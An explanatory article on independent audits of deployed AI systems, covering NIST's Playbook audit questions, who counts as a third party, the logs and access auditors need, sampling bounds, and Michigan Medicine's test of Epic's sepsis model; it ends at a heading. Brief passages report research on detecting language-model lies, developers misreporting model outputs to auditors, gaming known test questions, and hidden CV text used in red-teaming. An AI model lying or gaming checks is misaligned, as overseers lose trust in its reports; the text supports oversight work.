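# Independent Audits of Deployed AI Systems and the Questions in NIST's AI Playbook

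## What the Playbook asks and what counts as a third-party audit

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor reports a conclusion to the organisation, a regulator or the public. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes a long set of questions for organisations that build or use AI. A few of them concern whether an independent outsider could audit the system and whether its owner keeps the records needed for an audit.

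The questions are based on a larger document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress called for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it for voluntary use in any sector by developers (the organisations that build a model or system) and deployers (those that put it to use on people or tasks). It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. Map covers context, meaning what a system is for, whom it affects and what parts went into it. Measure covers tests and metrics, and Manage covers how the organisation responds to the risks it has found. Each function is divided into categories of numbered outcomes, so "MAP 4.2" is the second outcome in the fourth category of Map.

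The Playbook is the framework's online companion. For each outcome, NIST provides a background note, suggested actions, a reading list, and a set of questions under the words "Organizations can document the following". All the audit questions are in those sets.

### Where the questions stand

Four outcomes in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the official text of the framework, are relevant here. The questions come from the Playbook's pages for two of the framework's functions, *Govern* and *Map*.

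| Outcome | What the outcome covers | Question in the Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.1 | Policies on risks from third-party entities, such as suppliers | "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?" |
| MAP 4.1 | Mapping the technical and legal risks of a system's components | "How will the results be independently verified?" |
| MAP 4.2 | Internal risk controls for components, including third-party technology | "Can the AI system be audited by independent third parties?" |
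| MAP 5.1 | Likelihood and size of each impact on people and society | "Can the AI system be tested by independent third parties?" |

The Playbook has a companion question under both GOVERN 6.1 and MAP 4.2 about whether the organisation has mechanisms that support the system's auditability. Auditability means the features of a system and its owner that make an audit possible. NIST's examples are traceability of the development process, the sourcing of training data, and logs of the system's processes, outcomes and impacts.

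An organisation can truthfully answer yes under MAP 4.2 even if no auditor has ever looked at the system, because "can" refers only to possibility. That possibility is hard to judge from inside the organisation until someone tries an audit. The companion question is harder to answer yes to without checking, because it depends on whether the logs exist.

Answering the Playbook's questions is voluntary. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and lets organisations use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. NIST's *Playbook FAQ*, written before the first release, also treats the documentation questions as optional, saying that organisations can use them to record their risk management. Organisations do not send their answers to NIST, and NIST does not check them, so a company may write "yes" in its own files and do nothing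 more.

The suggested actions beside the two audit questions also don't include commissioning an audit. Under GOVERN 6.1, NIST recommends policies on thorough testing and on transparency into suppliers' systems, including knowledge of their training data and algorithms. Under MAP 4.2, it goes further and suggests keeping track of suppliers that prevent or hamper risk-mapping and treating their resistance as a sign of increased risk. The closest it comes to suggesting an audit is under MAP 4.1, where it suggests reviewing a supplier's test results, contracts and audit reports, which presumes that someone has already produced such reports.

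Elsewhere in the framework, outside examination is optional. MEASURE 1.3, as worded on NIST's *Measure* page, calls for regular assessments that involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" and/or independent assessors, so staff from another department would satisfy it. The framework's first draft put more emphasis on outsiders. It described the ideal evaluator of a system's benefits and risks as an independent third party or a suitable expert, according to a passage that BSA, a software industry association, quoted in its comments to NIST. The Map outcomes in version 1.0 do not include that phrase.

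### Questions about other people's components

The two audit questions appear under GOVERN 6.1, which is about risks from suppliers and other outside entities, and MAP 4.2, which covers a system's components in general. But NIST's background note to MAP 4.2 discusses only third-party technology, such as open-source or freely available tools. On a strict reading, then, both questions come up only when an organisation has bought or borrowed part of its system, and a company that built everything in-house might never reach them. MAP 5.1 covers impacts whoever made the system, but its question is about testing, which can involve much less than an audit.

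This placement makes the question harder for a deployer. A hospital or an employer that licenses a model holds some of the relevant records, such as logs of how its staff used the output, but the vendor holds most of the rest, including the training data and the development history. The deployer therefore cannot make the whole system auditable alone. It needs the vendor's agreement, which in practice means getting a clause into the contract before signing.

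The placement also makes the term "third party" ambiguous. In the questions under GOVERN 6.1, it refers first to the supplier that created the AI, then to the independent auditor, and then to anyone (a supplier, an end user, a worker) who might report a vulnerability. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of the people and organisations involved in AI, also counts "third-party entities" among those who develop systems. An organisation that files its vendor's own test report as a third-party audit has confused the supplier with the independent auditor.

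### The European source

NIST's audit questions come from a European text, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*, which came out on 17 July 2020. The European Commission had set up the group in 2018 as an independent body of experts. Both audit questions under GOVERN 6.1 match the 2020 list word for word, and the question about letting suppliers, users and workers report problems differs only by a hyphen. Under MAP 4.2, NIST reworded the two audit questions, changing "did you" to "can" and "are". NIST credits the list among its resources but dates it to 2019, the year of the pilot version, although the wording comes from the 2020 version.

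The pilot was part of the group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, and organisations tested it in the second half of that year. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), and the group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with companies. An online ethics guide, *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, reproduces the pilot's two auditability questions, so a comparison is possible.

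In 2019, the examples in the question about mechanisms were traceability and the logging of the system's processes and outcomes. By 2020, the group had tied traceability to the development process and added the sourcing of training data and the logging of positive and negative impact. Logging impact is a substantive addition because a log of outputs shows what a system did but not what happened to people afterwards.

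The pilot version of the question about independent audits applied only "in applications affecting fundamental rights (including safety-critical applications)", and it concerned whether the system could be "audited independently". The final version covers any AI system and specifies "independent third parties" as the auditors. The older wording might have covered an internal audit department with enough autonomy, but the newer wording is hard to read that way.

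The group moved the limit into a short introduction above the European document's questions, where it wrote that AI systems in applications affecting rights or safety "should be able to be independently audited". It added that this need not mean open access to business models and intellectual property. NIST took the questions but not the introduction. The American version is therefore broader, because it is not confined to rights or safety, but also weaker, because it omits the one sentence that set an expectation. It also omits the reassurance to companies about trade secrets.

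A little further down its list, the group asked two more questions that bear on deployed systems. It asked whether the organisation had foreseen third-party auditing processes, and whether the third parties' involvement went beyond the development phase. NIST included neither alongside its own two questions. The questions NIST did take came from a self-assessment tool, and nobody checks the answers to either questionnaire. The group offered no guarantee that a system assessed with its list would meet its requirements.

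### A framework under revision

The questions may change. NIST has posted a notice on these web pages that it is updating the framework and will then update the Playbook. NIST says the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction bears most directly on outcomes such as GOVERN 3, which is about workforce diversity. Auditing is not on the list, so the instruction gives no reason to expect NIST to drop the audit questions, but NIST could change more than the plan requires.

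By early December 2026 NIST had published no draft of the revised framework, so the 2023 framework and its questions still stand. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile (a version of the guidance for one field) on AI in critical infrastructure. By the end of September the agency had renamed its general AI page, first posted in 2017, to *Super intelligence*, but the page still links to the framework under its old name. The new label also appears on a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy has no bearing on the Playbook.

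### Audits and their neighbours

Several activities are called audits, and an organisation that has done one of them may believe it has answered NIST's question. In the glossary to its 2020 list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI defined an audit as "an independent examination of some required properties of an entity". The entity could be a company, a product or a piece of software. The word "required" is important because an auditor works from criteria set beforehand and reports whether the entity meets them.

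An evaluation measures how a system behaves. For a tool that ranks job applications, it might measure how often the top ten includes the people whom experienced recruiters would have picked, but it doesn't determine whether that number is good enough. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. Testers might hide text in a CV to see whether it pushes a weak candidate up the ranking. NIST suggests red-teaming under MAP 5.1 as a way to find a system's limitations. An impact assessment looks at consequences for people, usually before launch. For the ranking tool, it would cover who could lose an interview because of it, how likely that is, and whether the employer should use it at all. The European group wanted organisations to carry out an impact assessment on fundamental rights before using its list.

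An audit of the same tool could draw on all of these, but it would also need a standard, such as a minimum ratio between the selection rates of different groups, and a finding on whether the tool met that standard over a stated period. Without a standard, even excellent testing gives an auditor no basis for a conclusion.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits from "assurance", a term they take from business accounting. For them, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find faults. Assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They tried their assurance method on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both, and this broader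 use fits the Playbook better. An organisation that can trace how it developed a model and where it got the data has prepared for an examination of process as well as results.

### Who counts as a third party

Everyone agrees that an independent third party is an examiner with no stake in the result, but they disagree about whether a fee counts as a stake.

Certification bodies classify examiners by their relation to the product. A company that checks a system it makes is the first party. A customer that checks the system before buying is the second party, because it has an interest as a user. A body independent of both is the third party, even when the company pays it. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, uses this definition of a third party, as does certification of many ordinary products.

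Some academic papers on algorithm audits define first, second and third parties differently. In these papers, the first party is the company's own staff, and the second party is any contractor the company hires. Only an examiner with no contract with the company, such as a university group or a newspaper, counts as a third party. An outside firm that a software vendor pays to test its product is therefore a second party under these definitions, although a certifier would call it a third party.

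Kim and colleagues define "third-party" more loosely than either. They mean assessors "external to the team designing, developing, and deploying the AI system", and they don't specify who pays those assessors. Read literally, the definition would include employees on other teams at the same company, though elsewhere Kim and colleagues contrast audits inside the company with external ones by a third party. They prefer outsiders because outsiders are less likely to have a conflict of interest, but they note that outsiders may not get the data and information they need.

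The argument over words has lasted because the contract that makes a hired auditor suspect also gives the auditor access to the company's records. The client usually picks the firm, agrees the scope (the systems, versions, risks and period that the audit covers) and may decide who reads the report. A researcher with no contract avoids these constraints, but often can only send inputs to the system and observe its outputs. NIST does not define "independent third parties" under GOVERN 6.1 or MAP 4.2, so a company that would open its files only to a firm it chose could honestly answer yes if it used the certifiers' sense of the term and no if it used the researchers'.

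## What an auditor must be able to see

The Playbook's examples of auditability are traceable development, known sources of training data, and logs. Each covers several kinds of record, which different companies usually hold. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives a fuller definition that includes access to the data, decisions and processes, and the ability to trace how they connect.

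Auditability differs from transparency (whether information about a system is available) and explainability (whether people can understand how the system works). Even if a bank cannot explain why a neural network refused one applicant, an auditor could still check whether the network refused applicants at lawful rates, provided the bank kept records of its decisions and their results.

Even a simple system can have a problem that goes unnoticed until someone examines its data and documentation. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO chose which students' grants to check using a rule based on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. Verma and colleagues recount that DUO gave outside auditors its data and documentation, and the auditors found that the rule indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised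 in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation, with refunds for more than 10,000 students.

### The records of a refund assistant

An online shoe shop, invented here to illustrate the list of evidence, uses a chat assistant to handle refunds. The assistant reads the customer's message, the order record and the shop's refund policy, then grants the refund, refuses it or passes the case to an employee. A software vendor built the assistant. The vendor's software produces each answer by calling a large language model (an AI model that generates text). The model belongs to another firm, here called the model company.

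*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit that starts from a specific claim, which the auditor then checks against test results, logs, data and development records. Suppose the shop claims that the assistant follows the written refund policy in more than 99% of cases, and equally well for all customers. To check this, an auditor would want eight kinds of evidence.

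| Evidence | What it is | Who holds it | Question it answers | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Dated list of every version of the model, its instructions and its settings | Model company for the model, vendor for the rest | Which system made this decision? | The auditor cannot match test results to the system that customers used |
| Data provenance | Documented origin and processing history of the data | Model company for training data, vendor for any data it added, shop for orders and policy | Did the data suit the task, and did the firms have the right to use it? | The auditor may find a bias but cannot trace its source |
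| Test records | Test cases, pass marks and results, including failures | Model company and vendor | What did the firms know before launch? | The auditor has to repeat the tests or trust a summary |
| Decision logs | Input, output, time and version for each request | Vendor, and the shop if its contract provides for copies | What did the assistant do? | The auditor has nothing to sample |
| Outcome data | What happened next, such as payments, bank disputes and returned goods | Shop | Was the decision right, and whom did it hurt? | The auditor can count refusals but not wrongful ones |
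| Complaints and incidents | Reports of failures, and the response to each | Shop, and vendor for technical faults | Which failures did the tests miss? | Harm outside the test cases stays hidden |
| Human overrides | Decisions that staff reversed, with their reasons | Shop | Does human review catch mistakes? | The shop cannot back up a claim that people check the assistant |
| Change records | Who changed what, when and why, and which tests followed | Each firm for its own part | Does last year's finding still hold? | The audit goes out of date without anyone noticing |

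In the Playbook's terms, traceability of development covers the version history, test records and change records, sourcing of training data covers data provenance, and logging covers the other four items.

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant refused a valid refund on 4 June. The shop can find the complaint, the order and the policy that applied that day. The vendor has the conversation and, if its logs are well designed, the full text its software sent to the model, including instructions the customer never saw. The model company may be the only one that knows which version of the model generated the reply. If the shop's order record had the wrong delivery date, the assistant may have applied the policy correctly to bad data. The log would show no error, and the auditor would find the mistake only by checking the courier's records.

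*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) divides records in a similar way. The owner of a model has its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and the software that produced it. A company that deploys someone else's model has the logs, the instructions, the documents the model consults and traces of the actions it took. An outside investigator starts with only inputs and outputs. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), no single party sees the whole of a complex system, and outsiders often observe behaviour that never appeared in the developer's own tests.

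Even so, audits often stay inside one organisation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how AI systems fit with their surroundings, found that nearly 75% used an internal approach and only a quarter discussed the vendor's involvement. An internal auditor at the shoe shop would have the complaints and the payments but probably not the test records or the model's version history.

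Missing logs can hide misuse as well as error. In 2019 Buenos Aires linked its street cameras to a facial recognition system for finding fugitives. Verma and colleagues write that the system lacked oversight, logging and accuracy records, and that only a lawsuit revealed police had improperly run searches on nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives. Police wrongfully stopped or arrested at least 140 people.

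Some of these records are easy to misread. If the shop's staff reversed none of the last 1,000 refusals they reviewed, the assistant may be very accurate, or the staff may be clicking "confirm" without reading. An auditor can find out which by reviewing a sample of those cases independently or by adding a few known mistakes to the queue. The number of complaints is a poor guide to the failure rate because many customers give up without complaining, but complaints do point to failures that nobody thought to test for.

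An auditor cannot create most of these records afterwards, so an organization that wants an audit next year has to set up its logging now. Verma and colleagues report that poor logging is a common obstacle to audits, and that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once.

### What NIST and NTIA would have companies record

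NIST has started to standardise some of this paperwork. Its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed templates for documenting datasets and models, as groundwork for an international standard. The dataset template covers identity and version, intended use, legal terms, composition and provenance, evaluation, and maintenance. The model template has similar headings and adds design, training and governance. The longer versions have fields for a dataset's chain of custody (which organisations and processes the data passed through), a model's ancestry, changes after release, and incident reports.

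The templates would help an auditor with the model company's part of the refund assistant, but much less with the rest. NIST limited the outline to documents for the public and excluded documentation for audits. It also excluded whole AI systems, on the grounds that system documentation is less studied and practised. The outline therefore has no field for individual decision logs or human overrides, although it has one for reports on a model's performance after release.

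The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026. It kept the same limits but was less demanding. The 2025 outline recommended filling in every field of the basic templates, while the 2026 draft requires only the field in each that identifies the dataset or model. A more detailed default version requires a version identifier for any dataset that outsiders can obtain, but only recommends one for a model. A dataset's chain of custody and change log are optional, as is the field on third-party evaluation of a model, where a company may state who the evaluator was and what access it had.

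The draft also defines a model as only its architecture and learned parameters, which excludes the vendor's instructions, filters and link to the order database. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and has said the next revision may be the final one.

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a longer report on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives a broader list of what the agency thinks an audit should include. NTIA, like NIST, belongs to the Commerce Department. The table summarizes the list and adds the records that would help with each item.

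| What NTIA thinks an audit should establish | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether the system suits its intended, likely or actual use, and whether its processes, controls and performance match the claims | Test records, decision logs, outcome data |
| Whether it has reduced risks enough, in the view of independent evaluators or against a benchmark | Test records, incidents |
| Whether the data have adequate provenance, quality, relevance, breadth and governance | Data provenance |
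| Whether the organisation sought the views of workers, consumers and communities | Notes of consultations, complaints |
| Whether it monitors the system and deals with new risks | Change records, incidents, overrides |
| Whether someone with enough authority, and no direct part in developing or running the system, reviews it | Minutes and sign-offs |
| Whether documentation from the system's whole life is good enough to settle all of the above | All of these |
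| Whether stakeholders have had enough information about the use of AI, the training data and the system's limits | Notices to customers, published documents |
| Whether stakeholders can question the grounds for an output | Decision logs, explanations to customers |
| Whether the organisation contributes adequately to a database of incidents | Incident reports |

NTIA notes that most of these elements match actions in NIST's Playbook, and that the first can stand alone when an audit only checks a company's claims. The list goes well beyond the Playbook's examples, since it covers consultation, internal authority and what customers know. It uses "adequate" and "sufficient" throughout but leaves evaluators and future standards to define them, so it sets no pass mark. For the refund assistant, the auditor and the shop would have to agree on a pass mark, such as 99%, before starting.

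*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain. Documentation, disclosure and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation contributes to consequences such as liability, regulation and lost customers. On this view, a gap in the records weakens every later step, because a regulator or court has little to act on if the auditor could not reach a finding.

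### Access to the system itself

Besides records, an auditor may need to examine the working system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the kinds of access an auditor can have and what each one allows. Most of its categories come from security and software testing.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. For the refund assistant, that would be enough to submit pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's name and compare the answers. But there are far too many possible messages to try them all, so black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. They also don't show which part of a system produced a result. A refusal might come from the model, the vendor's filter or a badly worded policy. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing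 the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer) and retrain the model. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the result, which allows a much more systematic search for inputs that cause failures. Retraining on a few new examples can show whether the model still has a dangerous ability after safety training. Casper and colleagues also describe an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With access only to outputs, the auditor can only collect examples. If the model's internal values do not represent whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander in this way.

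Grey-box access lies between the two and gives a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that a model assigned to different words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses the term differently, to mean having the logs and instructions of a deployed system but not the model's internals. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" could therefore mean either.

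Casper and colleagues introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how a system was developed and deployed. It includes source code, documentation, training data and internal test results, and can extend to help from the developer's technical staff. Auditors use it to design better tests and trace problems to their causes. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets, for instance, found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in them that others had overlooked.

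Most of the evidence about the refund assistant is of this last kind, and it is more useful than the weights for checking the shop's claim. An auditor with only the weights could study the model for months without learning whether any customer got a refund. Proposals for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, often pair deeper access to the model with more information about it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. That pairing makes sense when searching for dangerous abilities, but the shop's auditor would need a lot of information and hardly any access to the model's internals.

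*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Outsiders have found serious problems without seeing inside a system. In 2016, ProPublica journalists studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, by comparing its scores with what defendants later did. They had no access to its secret formula. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. Outcome data made this comparison possible, but the defendants still could not examine how the tool had reached their scores.

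The same paper adds that black-box results are certain to match the system's behaviour in practice, though this holds only if the auditor queries the system that customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of "configuration drift", in which the instructions, filters, search sources or tools around a model change while the model stays the same. An auditor who tests the vendor's demonstration copy of the refund assistant might learn little about the live one.

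Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what deeper access is worth. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into a model each could see, how many queries it had and how large it was. The results depended heavily on the task:

- **Fairness.** The networks estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small models. For the larger auditing networks, more queries (from 4 up to 100) cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.
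- **Manipulation.** Here the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. Networks that saw only the final prediction did no better than a coin toss, however many queries they had. Access to the internals raised their accuracy substantially.
- **Lies.** The networks had to spot lies by four large language models. On a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. Further layers added almost nothing.

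The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The models in the first two tasks were also tiny, with five inputs each, and Goyal and colleagues did not test what documents or logs contribute. Still, the results are evidence against a general rule that more access makes a better audit. To compare how the refund assistant treats two groups of customers, an auditor should ask for more logs before asking for the weights. An auditor who suspects the vendor of doctoring its answers has more reason to ask for deeper access.

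### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers have reasons to refuse access. A model's weights can be extremely valuable, and anyone who obtained a copy could run it without the developer's safeguards. Training data and logs may contain personal information. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to extract training data or to copy a model's abilities into another model. Some companies also argue that deeper access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues quote Google's 2021 statement to the European Union that there would always be better methods, such as input/output auditing, "than direct access to source code", and they call the claim unsubstantiated.

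Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can examine a model without taking it away. An auditor can send an analysis to the developer's computers, which run it on the real model and return only the results. The auditor might first practise on a mock version of the model and its data. Auditors can also work with the weights in a secure room at the developer's premises, where they cannot copy them. On-site inspection is already used for nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors. The third safeguard is to bind auditors legally with confidentiality terms and conflict-of-interest rules, as is done for financial auditors, who routinely see sensitive accounts. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly recruit them.

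Each safeguard has weaknesses. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to make remote access both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit. Sharing a few of the weights may be harmless, while some calculations that use the weights could let an auditor reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. A secure room protects the weights, but the developer controls the room, the computers and perhaps which model is on them.

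Trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing all access. Auditors of ordinary information technology have full access to reports on operations and performance, as *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* points out, and many industries with valuable intellectual property still admit auditors. Verma and colleagues warn that a company may sometimes invoke trade secrets to keep outsiders away from its processes and data. Even if the model company's weights are a trade secret, that is no reason to withhold the shop's complaints or the vendor's test results.

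Privacy is harder to protect in the refund case, because the logs contain names, addresses and purchases. The vendor could mask these details before the auditor reads the sample, but if it masks names and languages, the auditor can no longer check whether the assistant treats different groups of customers alike. It might be better for the auditor to read the unmasked sample on the vendor's premises and take away only the counts.

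### How many logs to check

The auditor does not have to read every log. If the auditor draws n logs at random, compares each decision with the refund policy and finds no failure, that result limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, though the rate may still be above zero.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent logs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor's 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. This bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

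With 300 clean logs, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The exact figure is slightly lower, so the sample supports the shop's claim that the assistant fails in under 1% of cases. To support a claim of "under 0.1%", the auditor would need 3,000 clean logs. With one failure in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the auditor would have to read more logs before accepting the shop's claim.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

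- The logs are complete, and the auditor draws the sample at random. If the vendor chooses the logs, or if its software drops conversations that crashed, the bound does not apply.
- The cases are independent. Three hundred requests about one faulty batch of shoes are closer to one case than to 300.
- The auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who notices only half of them has a bound of 2%, not 1%. Outcome data help here, because some wrong decisions look right in the log.
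- The failure rate stays the same throughout the period, which in practice requires the same system and a similar mix of requests.

The bound also applies to customers as a whole, not to each group. If 30 of the 300 requests were in Spanish, the rule gives a bound of 3/30, or 10%, for Spanish speakers. The sample would support the first half of the shop's claim but leave the second half, about equal treatment, almost untested.

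An unannounced update violates the last assumption on the list. Suppose the auditor samples 3,000 logs from January to June, finds no failures and reports a failure rate under 0.1%. But the model company replaced its model on 1 June and kept the old name. If the shop gets the same number of requests each month, about 500 of the sampled logs come from the new model. The upper bound on the failure rate for the system customers now use is therefore 3/500, or 0.6%. A new model that failed in 0.3% of cases would still have a 22% chance of producing 500 logs without a failure. If the logs don't record the model's version, the auditor can't separate the two groups and may never learn that the model changed.

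If the update comes after the audit, the report is still accurate about the old system but contains no direct evidence about the new one. The shop may keep showing the report to customers in good faith, since neither the shop nor the vendor has changed anything.

The shop can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the vendor to use a fixed, dated version of the model, give notice before any change and record the version in every log. The vendor then needs the same promises from the model company, which may not give them to a small customer. Without those promises, the vendor can run the same test requests every week and look for shifts in the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a more formal method for audits of frontier developers, in which auditors build a statistical signature of the model they examined and use it to confirm that the same model is in use.

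Even with notice, new evidence takes time to collect. If the shop handles 100 refund requests a day, it will need three days to collect 300 logs from a new model and a month to collect 3,000. If the model company updates its model more than once a month, no version will stay in use long enough to support the 0.1% figure.

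## A hospital tests a vendor's sepsis warning tool on its own records

Unlike the shoe shop, which would have to ask its vendor for the decision logs, a hospital often has them already, because a warning tool that runs inside its patient-record software stores each score alongside the patient's test results, treatment and diagnosis. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, used such records to test the Epic Sepsis Model and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. Epic Systems makes the model, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems used its record software at the time.

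Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors can usually confirm it afterwards but often can't be sure while it is developing. Research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

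Epic's model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version was a formula with fixed weights for facts in the patient's record. Epic built it on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it sets off an alert. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms. Michigan Medicine used 6, within Epic's suggested range.

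The test began because of doubts at the health system, which was an Epic customer. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning there and had noticed how little vendors disclosed about their tools. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but no independent group had validated it.

### What the Michigan team found

The team studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

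The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from Epic's documents and earlier studies with its customers. The Michigan team got 0.63. The AUC describes pairs of stays and doesn't depend on any threshold, so some news reports were wrong to take this figure to mean that the model was right about 63% of patients.

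The other measures do depend on the threshold. The totals that the team published are enough to work out all four possible results at a threshold of 6:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity, the share of stays without sepsis that it correctly left unflagged, was 83%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis (the positive predictive value). Of the unflagged stays, 95% were free of sepsis (the negative predictive value), only slightly more than the 93% of all stays that were.

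Singh said that clinicians would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation reports 15 patients for a similar policy. If clinicians instead re-evaluated a patient at every alert, looking for sepsis that would develop within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case.

A warning is most useful when the staff have not already acted. Of the 843 patients the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics (given before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards). The paper reports these patients as 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, but they were a larger share of the patients without timely antibiotics. About 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model therefore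 flagged 183 of the roughly 870 patients without timely antibiotics, or about 21%.

### Why the hospital did not need the vendor's code

The analysis required each score and its time, and a record of who developed sepsis and when. Michigan Medicine had all of these from ordinary care. In a later study of 77,000 adults there, the researchers "only had to pull the data", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). White-box access to the model would not have helped them count the missed cases.

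The test is an in-between case for the Playbook's question about independent third parties. A certification body would class Michigan Medicine as a second party because it was a customer checking a product it used. The health system had no reason to favor Epic, but it had chosen the tool and the threshold itself. An outside auditor could have run the same analysis given the hospital's records, which suggests that a hospital can make this part of a system auditable without much help from the vendor.

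Health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Validation requires staff who can extract the data and defend a definition of sepsis. In an editorial accompanying the 2021 study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to employ data scientists for this purpose.

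### What the hospital's records left open

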